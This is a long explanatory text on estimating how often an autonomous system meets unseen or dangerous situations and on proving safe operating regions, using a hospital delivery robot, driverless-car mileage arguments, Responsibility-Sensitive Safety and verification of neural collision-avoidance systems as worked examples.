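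The method comes from wartime codebreaking, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. Users of the German navy's Enigma cipher machine picked three-letter sequences from a book that listed them all in random order. People tend to open a book at the same places, such as where the binding is creased, so some sequences came up repeatedly. Alan Turing wanted to estimate the chance that the current sequence had been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953, and statisticians now call the method the Good–Turing estimate.

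The calculation assumes one entry per shift. If the attendants recorded every type they saw, 40 ÷ 2,000 would estimate the average number of new types per shift. The chance of seeing at least one new type in a shift could be lower, since several might appear in the same shift.

### How wrong the estimate could be

The 2% is a best guess, and a regulator may want a limit that the true figure is unlikely to exceed. McAllester and Schapire proved one that holds whatever the types are and however their probabilities vary. With probability at least 1 − δ,

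missing mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3 ÷ δ) ÷ n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 2,000 shifts, the added term is 20.6 percentage points, so the limit is 22.6%. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) gives a tighter version with an added term of (1 + √2) × √(ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ n), which lowers the limit to 13.3%. With this version, reducing the added term to one percentage point would take about 255,000 shifts, or 35 years at 20 shifts a day.

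These limits are high because they allow for the worst possible distribution. If the 40 types are independent rare events, their number would typically vary by about six through chance, or 0.3 percentage points. The hospital can reasonably plan for about 2%, but without further assumptions it can promise the regulator only an upper limit of 13%.

An error that is small in percentage points can still be large in proportion to the true probability. If no type in the log had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, yet a type that occurs on one shift in 5,000 has a 67% chance of not appearing in 2,000 shifts. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can be proportionally accurate for every distribution. This matters little for balloons but a great deal for a missing type that could kill a patient.

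### Blind-spot mass

A situation that has occurred once is no longer new, but a single encounter is weak evidence about how the robot handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea to states with too little data. They choose a support threshold, τ, and define

B(τ) = total probability of the states that appear fewer than τ times in the data

With a threshold of one, this is the missing mass. With a threshold of five, it also includes everything seen one to four times. They then split a model's accuracy into two parts:

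accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in supported states + B × accuracy in blind spots

If B is 7% for the hospital's robot, and the robot handles 99.9% of supported situations and 90% of the others, it handles about 99.2% overall. Pal and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that the data impose on accuracy. But the equation holds for any division into two groups, and it gives a useful ceiling only if the system's success rate in its blind spots is known. If that rate is unknown, the robot's overall rate could be anywhere from 92.9% to 99.9%.

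The paper's main result comes from two very different datasets. One has 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking and climbing stairs. The other is a public sample of 275 hospital admissions, in which the state is the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. At a threshold of five, the blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both. Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the problem is general, and that about 95% of what such systems encounter in use is supported by too little data.

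There are several reasons to doubt this. Although the paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method, it computes all its results from observed frequencies, so a state seen 3 times in 275 gets a probability of 3 in 275 and an unseen state gets zero. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating the missing mass (the total probability of unseen states) this way gives zero whatever the data.

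The size of the error depends on the threshold. Suppose that, besides the 40 types seen once, the robot's log contains 15 types seen twice, 10 seen three times, 5 seen four times and 4 seen five times.

| Threshold | Blind-spot mass from observed frequencies | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 7% |

The Good–Turing column is one row ahead because the method removes each shift from the log before counting how often its type occurred. For the hospital admissions, the correction would raise the figure at a threshold of five from 94.9% to at most 96.7%. The mistake therefore hardly affects the paper's main result, but it would make the measure useless for estimating how much is entirely unseen.

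A more serious problem is that the result depends on how finely the researchers divided the states. In another set of wearable data, they began with 14 activities, then split them by sensor tilt and movement intensity. This raised the number of states to 44 and then to 78, and the blind-spot mass increased each time, although the recordings were the same. The 95% for the wrist sensors comes from a still finer division. If the states are activities alone, the five activities whose counts the paper lists have between 122 and 307 recordings each, far above the threshold of five.

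The hospital figure also reflects the small sample. A diagnosis that accounts for 1% of all patients has about an 86% chance of appearing fewer than five times in 275 admissions, so it would usually count as a blind spot. The two figures would have differed with different bins or more admissions, so their agreement to three decimal places looks like a coincidence.

The wrist recordings don't come from ordinary use either. Nearly 15% of them are forward or backward falls, a higher share than anyone would have in daily life. Developers can still use the measure to decide where to collect more data, especially the version that weights each state by the harm a mistake would cause. But it can't measure what share of real use is poorly supported unless the data come from real use.

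### Deciding what counts as new

The hospital's own estimate has the same weakness. Few types will occur only once if staff log every visitor as "person in corridor", but many will if they distinguish visitors with umbrellas from visitors with flowers. If the categories are so fine that every shift is unique, the estimate is 100%.

Staff could avoid fixed types by comparing situations directly. For each shift, they would check whether any other shift in the log was similar, using a rule they had written beforehand. If 30 of the 2,000 shifts resembled no other, there is about a 1.5% chance that the next shift will be unlike any in the log. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate in this way to measurements that never repeat exactly, such as speeds and distances. Feldman and colleagues prove that the extended estimate's mean squared error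 shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ n for any fixed rule of similarity.

*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) studies a related quantity, the probability of meeting anything similar to a state seen exactly k times, which helps with situations close to those seen only a few times. One new situation can resemble several old ones, which complicates the mathematics, but Yi shows that this overlap does not make the worst-case error grow faster than in the classical problem.

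None of this determines which rule the hospital should choose. A sensible rule would treat two situations as similar only if the robot's success in one is good evidence that it would succeed in the other. By that standard, the rule should probably group umbrellas with flowers but separate wooden doors from glass doors. However, the hospital can apply the rule only to differences that somebody notices.

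### New situations and harmful ones

Most new situations are harmless, so the 2% is not an estimate of risk. To estimate how often the robot will meet harmful new situations, the hospital can count only the once-seen types in which the robot failed. If the attendant had to stop the robot from hitting something in 4 of the 40, the estimate is 4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2% per shift.

Bubeck and colleagues developed this version for electricity grids. Operators need to know which combinations of faults could bring the grid down, but there may be more than 100,000 to check and only minutes to simulate them. The researchers used the number of dangerous combinations found exactly once to estimate how much danger remained undiscovered. They then ran the next simulations where that estimate, plus an allowance for uncertainty, was highest.

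The hospital has to define failure before it reads the log. Feldman and colleagues show that the estimate can be badly wrong if the same data determine both which cases count and how probable they are. A committee that reads the 40 surprises before deciding which were "really" dangerous could easily persuade itself to accept a lower estimate.

Fixing the failures can make the measured failure rate misleading. Suppose the developers patch each of the four and replay the log in a simulator. The robot now passes all 2,000 shifts, so its measured failure rate is zero. But if each patch works only for the type it was written for, the robot handles unseen types no better than before, and the estimate for those is still 0.2%. Feldman and colleagues analyse a similar case, a classifier that memorises the right answer to every example it got wrong. Its error on the recorded data is zero by construction,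 but its true error comes entirely from unseen examples that the original classifier would get wrong. Developers should therefore keep the failure counts from before the patches.

### The rule of three

Now suppose the hospital tries a better robot, which completes 2,000 shifts without a failure. The Good–Turing estimate for new harmful types is then 0 ÷ 2,000, or zero, but this does not show that the robot is perfect. The hospital can still work out how high the failure rate could be without making such a record surprising.

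If the robot fails on a share p of shifts, the chance of no failures in n shifts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left-hand side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 shifts, it gives a limit of 0.15% per shift at 95% confidence, or about one failure in 667 shifts. At 20 shifts a day, the hospital could still have a failure roughly every five weeks. This limit covers failures in both new and familiar situations. A single failure in the 2,000 shifts would raise it to about 0.24%.

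In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the same arithmetic to estimate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American traffic in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, one of the best-known figures in the debate over driverless cars. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

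The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require a fleet as safe as human drivers to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. The same 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that far. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a criterion for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated directly from the probability of driving that far without a death.

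At least one company, Waymo, has now driven about that far, reporting more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This does not complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires all those miles to be free of deaths. Their benchmark also covers all American roads, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

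Less severe harm is much easier to measure. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the human benchmark, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A difference that large is hard to attribute to chance. Similarly, the hospital will learn how often its robot bumps into trolleys much sooner than how often it breaks a patient's hip.

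### Using evidence from before the trial

The rule of three does not account for what the hospital knew before the trial, which may include the manufacturer's years of records from a similar robot and a thorough safety analysis. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the trial results, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors know enough to choose one, and when failures are rare, the choice can determine the estimate.

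Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only a limited belief, for example that they are 90% sure the robot fails on no more than one shift in 10,000. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim the assessors want to make.

Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most b, where b is higher than one in 10,000. In the worst case, the whole 90% sits at exactly one in 10,000, since any lower rate would make a clean trial more likely and so strengthen the claim. The other 10% sits just above b, where the claim is false but a clean trial does the least to rule that out. After n shifts without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are at least

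(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) × ((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − b))ⁿ

where θ is the initial confidence (0.9) and ε is the rate it refers to (0.0001). For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. With 2,000 clean shifts, the hospital can then claim a failure rate of at most 0.047%, about a third of the limit from the rule of three.

The method can also reduce the amount of driving needed. If assessors were already 90% sure that a car's fatality rate was no more than a tenth of the human rate, about 76 million miles without a death would make them 95% sure that it was below the human rate. Without that prior confidence, they would need 275 million miles.

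All of this saving comes from the assessors' initial 90% confidence. If they were only 50% sure, 2,000 clean shifts would support a limit of about 0.16%, no better than the rule of three. If they were 99% sure, they would need no trial, because their odds would already be 99 to 1. The method keeps assessors from adding unstated assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it can't correct for overconfidence in the one belief they do state. They should be able to cite evidence for that belief, such as how often earlier robots that passed the same analysis went on to fail.

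### Many rare hazards

How much a trial improves a robot depends on whether its failures have a few common causes or many rare ones. For example, two robots might each fail on 20 of 2,000 shifts, or 1%. One drives into the same glass door 20 times, while the other fails in 20 different ways. The developers then fix the cause of every failure they saw.

The first robot has no harmful types that occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of its remaining risk is zero. For the second, the estimate is 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%, the same as before the fixes. This would happen, for example, if the robot had 1,000 separate weaknesses, each causing a failure on one shift in 100,000. A trial of 2,000 shifts would reveal about 20 of them, and fixing those would lower the true failure rate from 1% to 0.98%. Halving the original 1% rate would take about 69,000 shifts, or nine and a half years at the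 hospital's pace.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a driverless-car developer who collects 100 million miles of road data and drives 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the data and a 90% chance of being absent from the tests. One such kind of event might be tolerable, but if there are 1,000 kinds, a car will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when this much of its probability is in rare events.

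Koopman and Wagner conclude that if the events that trigger failures have a heavy-tailed distribution, it may be too expensive to find enough of them before release. They do not show that the distribution is heavy-tailed, but developers can look for signs of it in their own records. If most of the failures they find are still of new kinds after long testing, there are probably many more kinds they haven't found.

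Koopman and Wagner propose that developers release a car when the evidence they can practicably gather gives reason to expect it is safe, then use data from operation to reduce the uncertainty. Near misses are especially useful because they are usually much more common than crashes, so developers can learn from them before anyone is hurt. The weakness is that the public carries the risk while the developer learns. Koopman and Wagner accept that the approach depends on a strong safety culture, and reject using the promise of later updates to excuse low standards at release.

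### Independent shifts in an unchanged hospital

The formulas for missing mass and the rule of three treat each shift as a separate draw from the same set of possibilities. The hospital's 2,000 shifts took place on only 100 days, and robots working on the same day meet many of the same conditions. If a pipe bursts and six robots encounter the flood, the log contains six entries of that type, so the flood no longer counts as a type seen once, even though the pipe burst only once.

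Dependence of this kind makes the Good–Turing estimate too low. Suppose that, besides the 40 types that occurred on a single shift, another 15 occurred on several shifts but all on the same day. Then 55 types occurred on only one day, which gives an estimate of 0.55 new types per day. Multiplying the original 2% by 20 shifts gives only 0.4. The hospital should use days as its unit, or weeks if conditions such as a ward closure last that long. Pal and colleagues have a similar problem with their second set of wearable data, in which each five-second recording overlaps the next by half, so neighbouring recordings are far from independent.

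Changes in the hospital are harder to correct for. Extending the trial to a full year would help account for the seasons but not for next year's building work. People may also give the robot more room during the trial because an attendant is walking beside it. Once the attendants leave, the hospital will have to watch for signs that conditions no longer match the trial.

The robot's software can change as well. Koopman and Wagner list software changes during a test campaign among the threats to its validity, along with driving only "easy" miles. After an update, the hospital's estimate of the chance of meeting a new situation is likely to remain valid, because that chance depends mostly on the building and the people in it. The limit on the failure rate applies to the old software, so the count of clean shifts has to restart from zero unless the developers can show that the update leaves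 the robot's behaviour unchanged.

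## Proving a safe region from a model of the system

All the evidence so far comes from observing the hospital's robot. Observation can show that failures are rare but can't rule them out. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many states, including ones the robot has never been in. To write a proof, engineers need a model, which is a set of equations for how the robot moves, with limits on anything the equations don't specify.

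These limits replace the list of situations. For example, engineers assume that the robot's brakes always slow it by at least some amount b, instead of listing floor surfaces. They then show that no behaviour within the limits leads from the region to a collision. The proof covers floors that nobody has thought of, provided that the brakes slow the robot by at least b on them.

### The robot's stopping distance

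Suppose the developers have cut the robot's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds. At speed v, it travels 0.3v before it brakes and at most v²/(2b) while braking. It is therefore safe from a still obstacle at distance d if

d ≥ 0.3v + v²/(2b)

On a dry floor, where b is 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1.58 metres to stop from its full speed of 1.5 metres per second. On a wet floor, where b is 0.5, it needs 2.70 metres. If its sensors reliably detect obstacles only within 2.5 metres, full speed is safe on dry floors but not on wet ones. Setting the right-hand side equal to 2.5 gives a speed limit of about 1.44 metres per second on wet floors.

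If a person may walk towards the robot at up to w metres per second, they can cover w × (0.3 + v/b) metres before it stops, so the robot needs that much extra distance. The table gives the highest safe speed, in metres per second, for different values of w.

| Fastest approach assumed | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (still obstacle) | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 1.2 (walking) | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| 3 (running) | 0.45 | 0.24 |

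The mathematics is equally sound in every row, so the hospital has to choose a row by judging how its visitors behave. If it allows for people running straight at the robot, the robot takes about three and a half minutes to travel a 50-metre corridor with a wet floor, and the nurses may well go back to carrying the medicines themselves. Even then, the proof shows only that the robot will not hit anyone while it is moving, so a person can still run into it after it has stopped.

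### Invariant sets, reachability and barrier functions

One formula is enough for a robot that brakes in a straight line, but for more complicated machines, engineers use general methods with the same inputs. Let x be the state, c(x) the action the controller takes in that state, and w what the surroundings do, which can be anything in a set W that the engineers allow for. The model gives the next state as f(x, c(x), w).

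An invariant set is a region S that the system cannot leave:

if x ∈ S, then f(x, c(x), w) ∈ S for every w ∈ W

If a set of states S contains no harmful state, and every step from a state in S leads to a state in S, then a system that starts in S never reaches a harmful state. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write the second condition for an automatic emergency braking system, EB, as EB(S) ⊆ S, where ⊆ means "is contained in".

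To find such a set for the robot and a still obstacle, let r be the part of the reaction time still to run, and let h be the spare distance:

h = d − rv − v²/(2b)

During the reaction time, d and rv shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Once the robot brakes at b or better, v²/(2b) shrinks at least as fast as d, so h cannot fall. While the robot is stopping, the states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant set. The robot only has to start its response before h, calculated with the full 0.3 seconds, drops below zero.

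Forward reachability begins with the states in which the system may start, R₀, and works out everywhere it could go:

Rₜ₊₁ = all states f(x, c(x), w) with x ∈ Rₜ and w ∈ W

The system is safe if no Rₜ contains a harmful state. Computers can rarely calculate these sets exactly, so they enclose them in simpler, slightly larger shapes, such as boxes. If no box contains a harmful state, the real system cannot reach one. If a box does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach that part of the box.

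Backward reachability begins with the harmful states, B₀, and repeatedly adds the states that could lead to them:

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ together with all x for which f(x, c(x), w) ∈ Bₜ for some w ∈ W

When the set stops growing, everything outside it is safe. This direction is often more useful for defining an operating range because it produces the range's boundary.

A version called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assumes the best possible controller instead of the one installed. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game in which the controller tries to avoid the unsafe set while a disturbance tries to force the system into it. A function g is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it. V(x) is the lowest value g reaches when both sides play optimally from state x, and the states to avoid are those where V(x) ≤ 0. If g is the robot's distance from a still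 obstacle, and b is the hardest the robot can brake, V is the spare distance h.

With a control barrier function, engineers don't calculate the reachable sets at all. They choose a function h that is zero or positive in the proposed region and negative in every harmful state. They then show that, in every state of the region, some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh for every w ∈ W

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all.

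Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second on a dry floor, with α equal to 1 per second and no reaction time. It needs 0.5 metres to stop. The condition requires no braking when the obstacle is 1.5 metres away, half braking at 1 metre and full braking at 0.5 metres. A program can check the condition many times a second. But, as Givens and colleagues point out, somebody has to supply or learn a suitable h beforehand.

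### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of such bounds for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is meant to show that a car will never cause a collision, provided that other drivers stay within reasonable limits. It is not meant to show that the car will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

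For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at vᵣ and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at up to B while the rear car accelerates at up to a for the whole of its response time ρ, then brakes at b or better. If the front car is standing still and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to the robot's.

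The proof is by induction. A collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. If the rear car always makes the "proper response" (braking at b or harder once the response time is over), it either regains a safe distance or stops without hitting the car in front. It may not set off again until the distance is safe, so each unsafe period ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of the rule for distances along the lane.

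Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, which Intel funded, and found that it misses some collisions. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. Suppose both are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), and the rear car can brake at 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity) but the front car at only 0.3 g. If the rear car takes half a second to respond and can accelerate at up to 0.3 g in that time, the original formula gives a minimum distance of zero, and the corrected one gives 1.4 metres. The original proof was valid, but it assumed that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, so it did not cover this case.

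The larger dispute is about the values to put into the formula. The rear car can't know how well the front car brakes. Koopman and colleagues note that better tyres, upgraded brakes and even the strength of the driver's leg could make a car stop faster than expected. The rear car's own brakes may have overheated, or its tyres may be on ice while the front car's are on a cleared track. Their figures, again with both cars at 25 metres per second, show how much these assumptions matter.

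| Rear car's weakest braking | Front car brakes at up to 0.7 g | No limit on front car's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 26.9 m | 72.4 m |
| 0.3 g | 86.4 m | 131.9 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 681.7 m | 727.2 m |

A car that always kept 727 metres behind the one in front would avoid this hazard but would be useless on most roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that setting the parameters involves a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and they want regulators to do it. Having regulators set them would settle who is responsible after a crash, but it would not make cars obey the limits.

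Another approach is to estimate the limits from traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how vehicles will move, infers braking and acceleration limits from their past movements to avoid excessive caution. This makes sense for prediction but is a weaker basis for a proof, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard when a child runs into the road.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into small pieces, which they call micro-ODDs, each with its own limits and its own proof. One might be dry, flat motorway and another a hill with patches of ice. Within each piece, the car can use the shortest distance that is safe there. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly identified its current piece, and they propose to handle this with probabilities. The hospital's separate limits for dry and wet floors are a small example,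 and they work only if the robot can tell that a floor is wet.

### Neural networks that steer aircraft

The robot's braking rule is simple enough to put directly into a proof. A neural network is too complex for that, but engineers can divide its inputs into small cells and use a verification program to find every output the network could give for inputs in each cell. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for VerticalCAS, the simplified program that advises pilots to climb or descend. They used 653,600 cells, with smaller cells where the aircraft were at similar heights. The verification program took about five and a half hours of processor time to find the possible advisories.

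They then worked forwards one second at a time, with the other aircraft in level flight. When pilots followed each climb or descend advisory with exactly the expected acceleration, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost safe horizontal separation. A near miss requires a vertical separation of less than 100 feet. After another 29 seconds the set of reachable cells stopped changing, so the result holds for all later times.

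Real pilots vary, so Julian and Kochenderfer loosened the limits on acceleration until the proof failed. With 5 feet per second squared of leeway either way, the guaranteed separation was still 101 feet, but with 6 it fell to 12 feet. The smaller leeway covers every acceleration that the program's design allows for after an instruction to climb or descend, but not all those it allows for after "clear of conflict", when pilots are largely free to fly as they choose.

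The proof also failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. If a pilot was still following an old instruction to climb, the program might reverse its current advice, and then reverse it again before the pilot had responded. The failed proof exposed this fault, and Julian and Kochenderfer fixed it by adding a rule against a second reversal, after which the proof succeeded.

They had less success with HorizontalCAS, a similar program that advises turns. Verifying it took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The proof held when each aircraft turned exactly as expected, but failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. After the networks were retrained to give warnings more readily, the proof held with 0.2 degrees per second of variation. With errors of up to 5% in the measured position, the verification program took about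 a hundred times as long and the proof failed. It also failed when the other aircraft was as fast as the pilot's own, because the other aircraft could in principle chase the pilot down.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a harder problem. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, and the prototype they studied uses 45 neural networks to advise turns. They allowed the full range of speeds for both aircraft, but simplified the rest of the problem by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows advice instantly, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

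Bak and Tran added a step that rounds each input to one of a finite set of values, so they could run the networks on every rounded input instead of analysing the networks' internals. They divided the possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and traced each one backwards, looking for a path that began with the aircraft safely out of range.

They usually found one within a minute. When they replayed the encounters without the rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a neural network.

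Bak and Tran then looked for a smaller range in which the system was safe. They proved that the version with rounding avoids collisions if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof would be of little use for most drones. A manufacturer would also have to include the rounding, because the proof does not apply to the original networks.

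Simulation would have misled engineers about which speeds are dangerous. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were also converging in height. They found only about one collision for every 14 batches, and the drone never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those collisions. By tracing backwards from collisions, they found one at 964 feet per second. Engineers relying on the simulations might have allowed drones to fly at 500 feet per second without evidence that this was safe.

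### More variables and camera images

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability usually calculates V at every point of a grid. With 81 points for each variable, three variables need 531,441 points. The robot's ten factors would need about 12 billion billion. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to estimate V, which avoids the grid but introduces errors that can make a dangerous state look safe.

Givens and colleagues train their network to err towards caution. In a six-variable problem with two aircraft, an earlier method called DeepReach labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, and theirs labelled 0.06% as safe. They also tested their method on a 13-variable problem in which a drone had to avoid a cylinder, where nobody can calculate the true answer for comparison. When they used the network to trigger overrides of the drone's ordinary controls, collisions fell to 5.2% of runs, from 8.5%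 with no override.

These networks still don't prove that a region is safe. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their equations is conservative, but a trained network only approximates that solution. In the six-variable problem, aircraft that started in states known to be safe collided in 7.8% of runs against an opponent trained to cause collisions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes value functions learned for problems with up to 80 variables, but such a function needs a separate check before anyone can treat it as a guarantee.

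Certified results exist for systems with many variables, but they answer narrower questions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) calculates where a group of six drones, with 72 variables in all, could go in two seconds. The certified region extends about 1.37 times as far in each position variable as 100,000 simulated flights did. But the drones start from almost exactly known positions and speeds, and certifying two seconds of flight from one small starting region is much easier than mapping every safe state.

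Cameras make the problem harder because the controller receives thousands of pixel values instead of a distance. Researchers handle this by replacing the camera with an image generator, a neural network that produces the pictures the camera might take in a given state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces only one picture for each state, which is easier to analyse but leaves out changes in lighting and weather.

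Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) include such changes in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They studied a simulated car that travels at up to 30 metres per second and uses a camera to brake for a stationary obstacle up to 60 metres ahead. They divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Pictures | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Computing time |
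|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

(A GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed most of the undecided colour cells.)

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. Even with full braking from the start, the simulated car could not stop in time from about 32% of the distances and speeds. The network's performance is therefore fairly close to the best possible.

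The state in this problem has only two variables, distance and speed, as in the robot's stopping formula. A person can work out the robot's safe region on paper, but the greyscale camera took 1,043 GPU-hours, even with pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. More accurate networks may take longer. In a trial with ten GPU-hours for each network, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells for a simple network and 10 for a larger one that judged distance more than twice as accurately.

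The guarantee also holds only for the image generator, not for a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the generated pictures resemble simulated ones, but they did not prove that the generator can produce every picture a real camera might take. Mud on the lens, for example, could produce a picture outside the set they checked.

### When the model is wrong

The hospital's simpler proof can fail in the same way, because a proof can be mathematically correct even when the real robot behaves differently from the model. Suppose a spilled cleaning product halves the robot's braking again, to 0.25 metres per second squared. A robot that obeys the wet-floor limit and detects an obstacle 2.5 metres ahead will hit it at about 1 metre per second.

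A missing variable can be more dangerous than a wrong value, and the stopping formula leaves out slope. On a ramp with an 8% gradient, gravity pulls the robot downhill at about 0.78 metres per second squared, which leaves only 0.22 metres per second squared of its dry-floor braking. From full speed, it would need about 5.6 metres to stop instead of 1.58. If the ramp is wet, gravity is stronger than the brakes and the robot can't stop. The hospital could add slope to the model or keep the robot off wet ramps.

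The formula also assumes the distance d is known. If the lidar can overstate distances by up to 10 centimetres, engineers can subtract that from every reading, which lowers the wet-floor limit from 1.44 to about 1.41 metres per second. They cannot correct this way for the glass door, which the lidar does not detect, so the robot would drive into it while obeying its speed limit.

The hospital therefore still has to test, but it can test the assumptions instead of every combination of factors. To check b, it needs to test the brakes on the slipperiest floors and steepest ramps with the heaviest load. It doesn't need to repeat these tests at every light level, because light has no effect on the brakes. To check the 2.5-metre sensor range, it needs to vary the light and try the objects that are hardest to detect, including glass. Both sets of tests are much smaller than the full grid of 9.8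 million combinations, but they can't show that the model includes everything that matters.

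## Inferring a safe region from tests

Engineers understand brakes well enough to write a formula for stopping distance, but nobody has an equivalent formula for a neural network that detects people in camera images. Suppose the hospital's robot relies on such a network, and the team wants to know how dark a corridor can get before the robot stops too late. The team has to test the robot at some light levels and infer what would happen at the rest.

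### Envelope expansion

Test pilots have long worked this way. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor describes the routine from his time as a US Air Force flight test engineer. Testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", the conditions in which they have most confidence in the design. They taxi the aircraft at low and then high speed before the first flight, which is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. They then try more demanding conditions in small steps until they have shown safe performance at the limits of the design. The results of this process, called envelope expansion, become operating limits for ordinary pilots.

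Testers need to measure how close each test came to harm, because a string of passes gives no warning of a failure at the next step. For the robot, the team could measure the gap between it and a test dummy when it stops. In an invented example, the gap is 0.70 metres at 500 lux (about the light level of a bright office), 0.68 metres at 400 lux and 0.66 metres at 300 lux. The team therefore expects 0.64 metres at 200 lux, but measures 0.60. The robot has still passed, but the gap shrank three times as much as in each earlier step, so the team won't test in dimmer light until it knows why.

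O'Connor warns that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's and may move if the system keeps learning. The same input can also produce different outputs. The hospital should therefore freeze the software during the tests and repeat each step several times.

### How far one test reaches

A passed test is evidence about nearby conditions only if something limits how fast the margin can change. Suppose the margin at a tested state is m and cannot change by more than L per unit of distance. At distance d from the test, the margin is then at least m − L × d. It cannot run out as long as

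d ≤ m ÷ L

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If the robot's gap cannot change by more than 0.004 metres per lux, the light level would have to change by at least 150 lux for the 0.6-metre gap measured at 200 lux to disappear. That one test therefore shows that the gap stays above zero between 50 and 350 lux.

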